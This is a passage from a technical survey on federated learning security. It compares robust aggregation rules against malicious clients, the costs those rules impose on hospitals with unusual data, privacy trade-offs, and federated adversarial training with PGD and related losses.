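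The server estimates them from the median of each parameter and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. These estimates worked nearly as well as the true values in Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests, but they can fail when honest clients form separate groups. For example, with seven clients at +1 and five at −1, the median is +1 and the median absolute deviation is 0. If the server starts from that median, it uses a radius of zero and ignores all five clients at −1.

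TQ's advantage is clearer in the experiments than in the proof. On MNIST, with 20 clients and half the data sorted by label, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 95.03% with five malicious clients, compared with 88.08% for the best alternative. With seven malicious clients, the figures were 91.54% and 65.00%. On CIFAR-10, with 25 clients, four of them malicious, and 40% of the data sorted, TQ's lowest accuracy was 68.24%, compared with 53.33% for the next-best rule.

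Much of this advantage came from attacks with large updates. Wang and colleagues scaled the inner-product attack so that five malicious clients out of 20 sent a reversed average nine times as long as the honest average. A distance-based rule can easily discard such updates. A rule equivalent to centred clipping did slightly better than TQ against attacks that stay close to honest updates. With seven malicious clients on MNIST, it scored 94.33% to TQ's 91.54% under "a little is enough" and 96.02% to 94.05% under the mimic attack.

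### RAGA: several local steps

Most of the proofs above assume that each client sends one gradient per round. *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) analyses RAGA (Robust Average Gradient Algorithm), which allows any number of local steps. Each client takes K steps and sends the average of the K gradients it computed. The server then takes the geometric median of these averages, weighting each client by the size of its dataset.

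The guarantee holds as long as malicious clients hold less than half the data. It also assumes a fixed upper limit on the length of every honest client's gradient, which can fail even for least-squares regression. For losses that need not be bowl-shaped, the average squared gradient approaches a limit of at most

(16C²θ + 8C²σ² + 2ε²) / (2C − 1)²

- C is the honest clients' share of the data.
- θ is an upper limit on the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the overall gradient.
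- σ² is the batch noise.
- ε is the tolerance in computing the geometric median.

The part of the bound that comes from local steps grows with (K − 1)(2K − 1), which is 10 for three steps and 171 for ten. It vanishes over time if the step sizes shrink suitably, so client drift need not leave a permanent error. Heterogeneity does leave one, through a term that is 16θ without attackers, about 28θ if attackers hold 20% of the data and 144θ if they hold 40%. An order-optimal bound would fall to zero without attackers, but this one does not, because the geometric median generally differs from the average.

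Zuo and colleagues tested RAGA with 50 clients, three local steps and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained with RAGA reached 79.25% accuracy without attackers and 77.14% when attackers held 40% of the data. With FedAvg, accuracy fell from 80.02% to 10%.

In RAGA's tests, however, the attackers only sent random Gaussian noise, which a geometric median can easily resist. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests with five malicious clients out of 20, the geometric median reached 96.46% accuracy under Gaussian noise but only 21.61% when the attackers reversed the sign of their gradients. They did not test RAGA, but their results suggest that its high accuracy may not hold under stronger attacks.

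### Giving the server trusted data

The server could avoid relying on an honest majority if it had some clean data of its own. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a small trusted dataset as a reference:

1. The server trains the current model on its own data to get a reference update x₀.
2. It gives each client the weight max(0, cos(xᵢ, x₀)). The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 or less if they are at a right angle or further apart.
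3. It rescales every client's update to the length of x₀, so that a very long update has no extra influence.
4. It takes the weighted average of the rescaled updates.

If three clients have cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3, their updates get weights of 64%, 36% and 0% in the average. Cao and colleagues used fewer than 100 trusted examples to train models about as accurate as those FedAvg produces without attackers, even when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious and had adapted their attack to the defence.

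The server's trusted data has to represent the clients well, especially when their data differs. Suppose ten honest clients have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another. If the trusted data covers all ten clients' kinds of data equally, each client's gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with the server's, and all ten get equal weight. If it covers only one client's kind, that client gets all the weight and the other nine get none.

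A company that trains a keyboard model might manage to collect 100 suitable sentences. A group of hospitals would find it harder to agree on a few images that represent every scanner and patient population, and the server would need permission to hold them. Liu and colleagues object that relying on server-side validation data compromises the privacy principle behind federated learning.

### Training more than one model

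If the server can train several models, it can give an unusual minority of clients their own model and may not have to decide whether to include them in the average. The separate model will serve these clients if they are honest and won't harm the majority if they are malicious.

**Clustering.** *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (Ghosh, Hong and colleagues, 2019) assumes that clients fall into a few groups, within which data are similar. Each client first trains a model on its own data. The server groups these models with a clustering method that tolerates outliers, then trains a separate model for each group with a robust rule. Honest clients within a group have similar data, so the classic rules work as intended.

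However, attackers can all join the same group. If 80 honest clients form four equal groups, 20 malicious clients, only 20% of the total, could equal the number of honest clients in one group. When honest clients form K equal groups, every group is certain to have an honest majority only if the malicious fraction δ is below 1/(K + 1), or about 9% for ten groups. Grouping also requires a rough estimate of the number of groups and enough data in each group to train its own model.

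**A shared representation with personal parts.** Clients can instead share most of a network and each keep their own final layers. The shared layers turn an input into features, and each client's personal layers turn those features into an answer. If two clients label the same photograph differently, each client's model can then predict the label that client uses. The server receives and combines updates only for the shared layers.

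In a linear model, client i's true parameters might be θᵢ* = Awᵢ, where all clients share the matrix A and wᵢ is specific to client i. When A and every wᵢ are correct, the honest clients' gradients for A are all zero, as in the earlier case of overparameterised models, even if their wᵢ are very different. The error that remains at the optimum can therefore disappear. The gradients may still differ greatly during training, so the breakdown point can be below one half.

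The benefit of splitting a model into shared and personal layers depends on whether one set of features suits all the honest clients. Each client also has to store its personal layers between rounds and have enough labelled data to train them. Malicious clients can still attack the shared layers, so the server needs a robust aggregation rule for those layers.

### Comparing requirements

Comparing every pair of updates takes a lot of computation for large models, but the server can reduce this by comparing compressed copies. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply each update by a random matrix that approximately preserves distances. The server uses the compressed updates to choose each client's weight, then applies the weights to the full updates. For 100 clients, about 8,000 numbers per update are enough to keep every squared distance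 within 50% of its true value with 99% probability, however large the model is. With this much distortion, the error bound triples. The technique suits Krum and the geometric median but not coordinate-wise rules, because the random matrix mixes the parameters.

In the table, n is the number of clients, d the number of parameters and f the number of malicious clients the server prepares for. The tolerated shares of malicious clients apply to combining one set of updates, but training can fail at a lower share when honest gradients differ strongly.

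| Method | What it assumes or needs | Malicious share tolerated | Approximate server cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | A bucket size suited to δ | sδ below 1/4 for Krum, below 1/2 for the medians | nd, plus the rule on n/s inputs |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | A valid f and a robust rule | Below 1/2 | n²d, plus the rule |
| Gradient splitting | A valid f, a robust rule and a suitable number of groups | Below 1/2 | The rule on every group, plus nd |
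| BOBA | Mainly label skew; a few labelled examples at the server | Depends on how many honest clients hold each class | Repeated low-rank fits, each about nd times the number of classes |
| Adaptive clipping (ARC) | A valid f and a robust rule | Below 1/2, if the rule allows it | nd + n log n, plus the rule |
| Truncated-quadratic aggregation | A valid f and a good estimate of the honest spread | Below 1/2 | nd per iteration |
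| RAGA | Bounded gradients | Less than half the data | nd per iteration |
| FLTrust | Clean, representative data at the server | Can exceed 1/2 | nd, plus training on the server's data |
| Clustering | Distinct groups of similar clients | Below 1/(K + 1) for K equal groups | Clustering, then one robust training run per group |
| Shared representation | Features that suit everyone; clients that store and train personal layers | Depends on the rule for the shared part | The rule, on the shared parameters only |

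## What does robust aggregation cost, and who bears the cost?

A robust rule can ignore honest clients whose data is unusual, as the earlier examples with the median showed. If one hospital in ten treats older patients, those patients may get a model that their records did not influence. Overall accuracy may barely change, because that hospital has little weight in it.

### Tests on real hospital data

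Most of the experiments described so far split a standard dataset among artificial clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) instead used three medical datasets from the FLamby benchmark, divided by the institution or region that the records came from. Each dataset in FLamby has only two to six clients.

| Task | Sites | Largest site's share of training data | Smallest site's share | Model |
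|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% (199 patients) | Switzerland, 6.2% (30) | Logistic regression |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | Northeast, 28.6% (248 patients) | Canada, 4.6% (40) | Linear survival model |
| Skin lesions | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% (9,930 images) | Centre 5, 1.9% (351) | Linear classifier on features from a pretrained network |

Malkani compared plain averaging with seven robust rules: the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan, geometric median and centred clipping. He ran each rule with equal weights and, where possible, with weights proportional to the amount of data at each site. Every site and every pair of sites took a turn as the attacker. The study consists of 54,214 training runs.

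Several methods cannot be used with groups this small. To tolerate one attacker, Krum and MultiKrum need five clients and Bulyan needs seven, so none of them suits the four heart hospitals. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other two, which makes it identical to the median. With six sites, Bulyan is still unusable, and Krum and MultiKrum cannot tolerate two attackers. Bucketing helps little because six sites make only three buckets of two.

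### Data-share dictatorships

Weighting sites by how much data they have usually makes sense, because a site with more patients produces a more reliable update. In Malkani's tests with honest sites, weighting raised the accuracy of plain averaging on the heart data from 70.9% to 74.3%.

A data-share dictatorship arises when one site has more than half the data and the server uses a weighted median or geometric median, because the result is then that site's update, whatever the others send. Among the six skin centres, centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight. The weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights reaches one half, and that point always falls within centre 0's share. The geometric median also returns centre 0's update, because each site's pull on the result is limited to its weight and the other five centres have a combined pull of only 46.6%.

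This happens even if everyone is honest. When the server switched from weighted averaging to a weighted median, centre 1's accuracy on its own patients fell from 74.3% to 43.1%, and centre 4's fell from 48.8% to 33.5%. Centres 1 to 5 would have lost at most 0.7 points of accuracy by leaving the group. If centre 0 is malicious, the server adopts its update. In most of the attacks, this reduced the weighted median's accuracy to about 12%, close to random guessing.

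### Who lost accuracy

With equal weights, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave less influence to sites whose updates were further from the rest. These were not always the smallest sites:

- **Heart disease.** Switzerland, the smallest hospital, had between 49% and 66% of the influence that an equal share would have given it.
- **Skin lesions.** Centre 0, the largest, had 43% of an equal share with the geometric median, while the smallest centre had more than 1.5 times its share. The smallest centre's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, but balanced accuracy, which counts every type of lesion equally, fell from 49.6% to 44.2% overall.
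- **Breast cancer.** Krum selected Canada's update in about 73% of rounds, although Canada had only 40 training patients. The share of patient pairs that the model ranked correctly by survival fell from 82.0% to 69.0%.

Robust rules did not always reduce accuracy when everyone was honest. On the heart data, the equally weighted median was more accurate than equally weighted averaging, overall (72.8% against 70.9%) and at the worst-served hospital (69.8% against 66.6%). But the weighted median gave Switzerland no influence, and its accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% for weighted averaging.

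An attack can also harm one honest hospital while overall accuracy looks normal. On the heart data, Malkani had the attacker send values one standard deviation from the honest mean. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points with the median but only 0.3 with plain averaging.

### Lost data or a failed defence?

When a large hospital turns malicious, the other hospitals lose that hospital's honest data and also suffer the attack. Malkani measured the two losses separately by repeating each run without the malicious hospital and giving the others exactly the same batches of data. The table shows the results for the skin data when centre 0 attacks. It leaves out the "a little is enough" attack because that attack used part of the attacker's honest update, which would have distorted the comparison.

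| Rule | Points lost with the data | Further points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Plain average, weighted | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 12.1 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, most of the loss under the robust rules came from the missing data, which no aggregation rule can replace. The weighted median did more harm than weighted averaging, but the weighted trimmed mean did not, because it counted every site equally during trimming and applied the weights only afterwards.

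The study used only linear models, and some groups are tiny. The breast cancer test set contains just 32 deaths, so the results for individual regions are unreliable. Malkani also assumed that sites report their true dataset sizes. A malicious hospital could overstate its patient count, which would make weighted rules even riskier.

### Are the assumed attackers too strong?

Many experiments assume that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for services that train on phones. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Phones cost about $25 each, and the attacker would also have to break their security and avoid detection. Someone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords. An app insider who could reach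 that many phones would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed much lower limits on the share of malicious clients. They assumed that an attacker who can only corrupt the data on a device might compromise 0.1% of clients, and one who can rewrite updates might compromise 0.01%. The server samples few clients per round, so at these rates most rounds would include no malicious client.

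They concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust under these conditions, but their evidence is mixed. For a handwriting test with 34,000 simulated clients, the paper's introduction reports an accuracy of 83.4% without an attack, 81.4% with corrupted data and 73.4% with rewritten updates. But the results section reports losses of about 5 points for corrupted data and 2 for rewritten updates. A 10-point loss would be serious by the paper's own standard, since it describes a fall from 85% to 78–82% as significant for a commercial service.

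Their accuracy measure also favours averaging. They recorded the highest accuracy a model reached during training, but they acknowledge that a single selected attacker can stop an averaged model from learning anything more. If three of the 34,000 clients are malicious and the server samples 50 per round, the chance of selecting at least one is 0.44% in any round, but about 89% over 500 rounds. Most runs would therefore end with a ruined model, and the company would have to notice the damage and restore an earlier copy.

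Their evidence for a simple defence is stronger. Norm-bounding shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, then averages the updates, which is equivalent to one step of centred clipping with zero as the reference point. With up to 1% of clients malicious, it kept the accuracy loss below one point in most settings, about as well as MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. It needs little more computation than plain averaging. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, norm-bounding lost up to 5 points, while the other two rules lost nothing.

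In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a server that samples 10 of 100 clients in each round. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. When they limited attackers to between 1% and 10% of clients and sampled clients at random, several attacks that had seemed reliable became weak or conspicuous. Only three of the 14 platforms they surveyed list a robust aggregation rule, so companies appear to see little need for one.

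A percentage limit means little without the number of clients, though. *XFED* (2026) tested attacks on a simulated system of 10,000 clients, with 1% selected per round. Against the SignGuard defence, accuracy fell by about 22 points with 5% malicious clients and 73 points with 20%. In a system of that size, 5% is 500 devices, which would cost $12,500 at $25 each. A small app may therefore be much easier to attack than Gboard.

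For hospitals and banks, however, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider rewritten updates an impractical threat, because these clients have contracts and professionally maintained software. They also found that corrupted data had no effect on averaging, but they tested 50 institutions, whereas one bad site in a group of four is a quarter of the clients. Malkani points out that hardware faults, miscalibrated scanners and mistakes in matching labels can also produce bad updates without malice.

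### When plain averaging beats robust rules

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues studied attackers who can change only the labels on their own training data. For example, some users of a shared spam filter might mark spam as legitimate. Their devices still follow the training protocol, so the false labels affect the model only through ordinary training.

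If a fraction δ of clients have false labels, the plain average is

(1 − δ) · (honest average) + δ · (poisoned average)

Let δ be the fraction of clients that are poisoned, and let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average. The plain average is then at most δA from the honest average, so its squared error is at most δ²A². For a robust rule, the squared error is at most ρ²ξ², where ξ is the greatest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, and ρ is a constant that depends on the rule. Peng and colleagues proved that ρ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is below one third. With 30% poisoned clients, ρ is at least 0.75, so if A and ξ are equal, the robust rule's limit on squared error is at least six times the plain average's.

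The result depends on two conditions. First, honest clients must differ from each other about as much as poisoned clients differ from them. In a simple classifier, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. A false label can change that gap only by a limited amount. If each honest client has only one class, honest gradients differ from each other about as much as poisoned gradients differ from them, so A and ξ are of the same order. If the data is IID, ξ is close to zero but A is not, and the robust rule has the better guarantee.

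The experiments largely fit this pattern. Peng and colleagues used ten clients, one of which had false labels. When each client held only one class, averaging was the most accurate method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On IID data, averaging was clearly worse than the robust rules for a simple classifier on MNIST, although neural networks did well with almost every method. With a moderate Dirichlet split, two robust rules beat averaging for the simple classifier.

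In the one-class test, no method did as well as training without an attack. The poisoned client had all the training images of one digit or object, so the honest clients had no examples of it. Part of the shortfall therefore came from lost data, as in the hospital study.

The second condition is that attackers can change only labels. If a client can write its own update, A has no limit, and one such client can force the average to any value. The theorem therefore does not show that averaging is safe in general, and a server will rarely know how much access an attacker has. Norm-bounding is a partial solution because if no update can be longer than τ, a malicious one can be at most 2τ from the honest average.

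### Secure aggregation hides what the server needs to inspect

With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the combined result. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random number, such as 700. One adds it to its value of 1 and sends 701, and the other subtracts it from its value of 1 and sends −699. The server adds these to get the correct sum, 2, but cannot recover either original value. If one client had started with −35.2, the server would get a different sum but could not identify which client was responsible.

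The server therefore cannot apply most robust rules or even check an update's length. Pillutla and colleagues' geometric median avoids the problem only if malicious clients calculate their weights honestly. Other cryptographic methods can combine privacy with robustness, but in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) consider them too computationally demanding to be practical. Many companies do not face this conflict yet, because only four of the nine industrial platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey support secure aggregation.

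### Differential privacy adds noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a participant from what a system publishes. User-level differential privacy protects a client's whole dataset. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of the honest clients' data that differ in one client's dataset. For every set Q of possible outputs, the definition requires

P(output from D is in Q) ≤ e^ε · P(output from D′ is in Q) + p

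A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and p is a small allowance for failure. Systems meet this requirement by adding random noise, and its effect on robustness depends on who adds it.

Noise that clients add to their updates before sending them can hide attackers. Suppose honest values are close to 1 and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A malicious value of −9 then looks ordinary. With 750 honest and 250 malicious clients, the noise in the honest values nearly cancels in the average, but the malicious values lower the average by 2.5.

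Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone trusts the server. In their method, ByzULDP, the server sees the clients' updates and adds noise only after combining them:

1. Each client shortens its gradient to at most length C and sends a running average of its gradients.
2. The server mixes each client's message with the previous round's published result, which gets weight β. One client can then change the new result less.
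3. The server takes the trimmed mean, adds noise and updates the model.

The method meets the privacy definition if the variance of the noise is

32(1 − β)²C²T log(1/p) / (n²ε²) · (1 + 4(2 + ν)²/ν² · f/n)

where T is the number of rounds and ν is a positive number for which n ≥ (2 + ν)f. Halving ε quadruples the variance, and doubling the number of clients at the same malicious fraction quarters it. Robustness also requires more noise. With 1,000 clients, preparing for 250 malicious ones makes the last factor 5, compared with 1 for none.

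Xiang and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable. In the worst case, no method that meets the privacy definition can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of

δG² + (1 + δ) · dG² log(1/p) / (ε²(n − f)²)

Here δ is the fraction of clients that are malicious, d is the number of parameters, and G² measures how much honest clients still disagree at the optimum. The first term is the error from the earlier two-world argument, and the second is the error added by privacy. With 250 malicious clients out of 1,000, the second term is about 2.2 times as large as with none. It can easily exceed the first term in a large model because it grows with d.

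For losses that curve upwards everywhere, ByzULDP's guaranteed error has the same order as this minimum, apart from a factor that depends on the loss's curvature. A gap remains between the guaranteed error and the minimum for the kinds of loss that neural networks have. The proofs require honest clients' gradients to be fairly similar and cover only one gradient per client per round.

The privacy requirement changes which rules work well. Suppose 501 clients send 0 and 500 send 1. If one client switches from 0 to 1, the median also changes from 0 to 1, so the server would have to add a lot of noise to hide that client. A trimmed mean that drops 250 values from each end changes by only 1/501. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on two simple image datasets, with 250 of 1,000 clients malicious, the trimmed mean was the most accurate rule under privacy noise. Centred clipping was the only other rule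 to reach useful accuracy within their method.

The guarantee protects clients from one another and from anyone who studies the model, but not from the server. CAFCOR, an earlier method, does not require a trusted server because clients add coordinated noise themselves. With 250 malicious clients out of 1,000 and a large model, the privacy part of CAFCOR's error bound is about 200 times as large as ByzULDP's, ignoring constants.

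### When is a robust rule worth using?

A small group of institutions has good reason to use a robust rule if a single bad site is plausible. In Malkani's tests with equal weights, plain averaging lost 9.4 points on the skin data and 8.8 on the cancer data when there was one attacker. The robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5 points on the skin data and 1.5 to 2.9 on the cancer data, measured from their own starting levels. On the heart data, they ended up no more than a point better than averaging.

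Equally weighted centred clipping is a reasonable default for such a group. With honest sites, it came within 0.2 points of averaging on the skin and cancer data and was 2.5 points better on the heart data. It is not always the strongest defence. An attack by the Northeast region lowered its score by 8.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the median. Excluding a hospital merely because its updates look unusual can make the model much worse for that hospital's patients. Hospitals left out of training lost up to 34.4 points on their own patients in the heart tests and up to 42.0 in the skin tests.

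Limiting the length of updates and the amount of data per client is probably enough to protect a service with millions of phones from attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. A more elaborate aggregation rule makes more sense for a small app, where a few hundred devices could be a substantial share of the clients. Plain averaging without any limits makes sense only if honest clients' data differ greatly and attackers can do no more than falsify labels.

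## What happens when clients train on adversarial examples?

Robust aggregation does not protect the finished model from adversarial examples, so clients also need to train on them. This adversarial training makes federated models more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs, and it works much less well when clients' data differ.

### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training looks for parameters w that give a low loss on the training inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could make:

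min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an input, y is its correct label and L is the loss.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no single value, such as a pixel's brightness, can change by more than ε.
- E is the average over the data.

The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation trains the model to keep that loss low. If the loss is low even for the worst allowed change, no attack within the bound can succeed. In federated adversarial training, each client's loss Fₖ(w) becomes its average worst-case loss on its own data, and training still aims to minimise the weighted sum of the clients' losses.

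The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient here measures how the loss changes with the input while the parameters stay fixed. The sign function keeps only whether each component is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to its edge.

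Suppose a model classifies images of just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 255. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 30, and it answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A cat image with pixels (100, 150) scores 20. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 and uses a step size of 5:

1. The loss rises if x₁ falls or x₂ rises, so the first step gives (95, 155). The score is 5, and the model still answers "cat".
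2. The second step would give (90, 160), but both pixels would then be 10 away from their original values. The projection moves them back to (92, 158). The score is −4, so the model answers "dog".

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of the full size ε. It would reach the same point here because this model's gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network the signs can change along the way, so several small steps usually do more damage. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two attacks in central training on CIFAR-10. A model trained on PGD examples classified 47.05% of FGSM-altered images correctly, compared with 27.27% for a model trained on FGSM examples.

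PGD usually starts from a random point within the bound. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their best models had more than 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. These models had to be larger than ordinary classifiers because a robust decision boundary can have a more complicated shape.

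Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step requires a gradient calculation, so training with ten steps takes roughly 11 times as much. In *CalFAT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) expected adversarial training to matter most for small groups of institutions with powerful computers, so they used five clients in most of their tests.

### Testing with AutoAttack

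PGD can overestimate robustness because it may miss adversarial examples when a model's gradients are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes less likely. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square, a black-box attack that alters random square patches. The model counts as robust on an input only if all four attacks fail.

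In Chen and colleagues' tests on label-skewed CIFAR-10, a model from federated PGD training had 26.74% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20) but 22.47% against AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. FedGAIRAT, which gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, had slightly higher robust accuracy than federated PGD training under PGD-20 (27.20%) but lower under AutoAttack (21.96%).

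### The training losses

Researchers have proposed several losses for adversarial training, mostly to recover some of the clean accuracy that it costs. Four of them appear again and again in federated comparisons:

- **PGD training** uses only the adversarial example and the correct label.
- **Adversarial logit pairing (ALP)** adds a penalty if the model's raw outputs for the original and the adversarial example differ.
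- **TRADES** trains on the original input for accuracy. It uses the adversarial example only to keep the model's predictions for the two inputs similar.
- **AVMixup** extends the adversarial change beyond the permitted bound, usually to twice its size. It then trains on a random point between the original input and this more extreme one, with a less certain label the further the point is from the original.

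The table gives the formulas as Zhang and colleagues write them. CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. β weights the second term.

| Method | Loss | Value in the example, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CE(f(x_adv), y) | 0.91 |
| ALP | CE(f(x_adv), y) + β‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖² | 0.91 + 5.76 = 6.67 |
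| TRADES | CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x_adv) ‖ f(x)) | 0.13 + 0.65 = 0.78 |
| AVMixup | CE(f(x_av), y_av) | 0.45, for one random point |

The last column continues the example of the two-pixel cat. Suppose the model's raw output for "cat" is its score divided by 10, and its raw output for "dog" is 0. It then gives "cat" a probability of 88% for the original image and 40% for the adversarial one. ALP has a large penalty because the raw output for "cat" fell from 2.0 to −0.4. TRADES has a small first term because the model is right about the original image.

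For AVMixup, doubling the change gives (84, 166). The point a quarter of the way from the original to there is (96, 154), and its label might be 90% cat and 10% dog. The values for different methods are not comparable, since each method is designed to lower only its own loss.

### The first federated protocol

Zizzo and colleagues published the first protocol for federated adversarial training in 2020. In every batch of N examples, a client replaces K with adversarial versions and leaves the others unchanged. It then adds up the gradients for both kinds:

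Σ ∇L(x_adv, y; w) over the K adversarial examples + Σ ∇L(x, y; w) over the other N − K

The rest of the round follows FedAvg. The ratio K/N determines how much of the training is adversarial. At 0, the protocol is ordinary federated learning, and at 1, clients train only on adversarial examples.

Zizzo and colleagues first tested training on adversarial examples with 51 honest clients that had equal amounts of data and all took part in every round. The ratio was 0.5.

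| Dataset | Central training: clean | Central training: robust | Federated: clean | Federated: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15% | 92.76% | 99.09% | 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.33% | 80.35% | 88.67% | 69.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.20% | 38.58% | 70.29% | 35.59% |

On CIFAR-10, federation lowered robust accuracy by three points and clean accuracy by about five. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, robust accuracy fell by 11 points and clean accuracy by less than one. In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests, clients sent an update after every batch, so their models had little time to diverge. Systems that train longer between rounds to reduce communication could do worse.

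The next experiment used the FE-MNIST handwriting data, which is naturally non-IID because each client's data comes from a different person. Three clients took part in each round, and each went through its data once. Training was unstable and failed to converge with a ratio of either 0.5 or 1.

Adversarial training worked when clients started with fewer adversarial examples. Zizzo and colleagues used a ratio of 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and then raised it to 0.8 for the other 2,300. The model reached 33.69% robust accuracy and 72.28% clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. Raising the ratio to only 0.5 gave 27.68% robust and 74.81% clean accuracy, so the additional adversarial examples raised robust accuracy by six points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Waiting until round 400 to raise the ratio made training much slower.

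Central training on the same data also failed to converge at ratios of 0.5 and 1, so differences between clients were probably not the only reason for the early failures. With a similar gradual start, central training reached 37.21% robust and 82.11% clean accuracy, though the comparison is not exact because the central model used a different optimiser. Judging by the stronger PGD test mentioned earlier, all the robust accuracies are probably too high.

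The benefits were uneven across clients, and the model tended to be more robust for people whose handwriting it recognised well. Zizzo and colleagues found the best ratio by trying values from 0.5 to 0.9, but they warn that this search may be impossible in a real system, where the data stay with the clients.

### Five losses and four federated algorithms

Zhang and colleagues combined five training losses with four federated algorithms. The fifth loss, MMA, uses the adversarial example if the model classifies the original correctly, and the original otherwise. The algorithms were FedAvg, SCAFFOLD, FedProx and FedNova. FedProx penalises clients for moving far from the global model, and FedNova corrects for clients that take different numbers of local steps.

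The results with FedAvg were:

| Loss | IID: clean | IID: robust | Non-IID: clean | Non-IID: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 57.99% | 31.95% | 46.84% | 26.79% |
| ALP | 62.81% | 31.84% | 56.16% | 28.78% |
| TRADES | 64.94% | 32.93% | 60.94% | 27.06% |
| MMA | 65.14% | 30.29% | 59.69% | 28.64% |
| AVMixup | 66.14% | 32.27% | 61.17% | 28.56% |

Every training loss gave lower clean and robust accuracy on non-IID data than on IID data. Clean accuracy fell most with PGD training, by about 11 points, compared with four for TRADES and five for AVMixup. On non-IID data, replacing PGD training with AVMixup raised both clean accuracy, by 14 points, and robust accuracy, by nearly two.

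No combination did best on every measure. On non-IID data, FedNova with ALP had the highest robust accuracy, 29.18%, but its clean accuracy was only 55.80%. FedNova with AVMixup had the highest clean accuracy, 62.04%, with 28.12% robust accuracy. The survey doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so a one-point difference in robust accuracy may be due to chance. It also averages robust accuracy over four attacks, including the relatively weak FGSM, so the reported figures are higher than the accuracy against the strongest attack.

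The drop in accuracy on non-IID data varies greatly between tests. In another comparison in the same paper, using FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of PGD training fell from 58.75% on IID data to 15.27% on non-IID data. The IID figure is close to the survey's, but the non-IID figure is about a third of the survey's non-IID figure. The two tests may have divided the data differently.

This second comparison also included ordinary training. Differences between clients reduced its clean accuracy from 78.80% to 61.10%, a drop of about 18 points. The drop was larger for all four adversarial methods, at about 22 points for TRADES and AVMixup, 30 for ALP and 43 for PGD training.

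Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with five clients. PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave 75.89% clean and 42.16% robust accuracy on IID data, but 46.96% and 26.74% when labels were distributed very unevenly across clients (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). With 100 clients and the same parameter, accuracy was 23.86% and 15.37%, though each client also had much less data.

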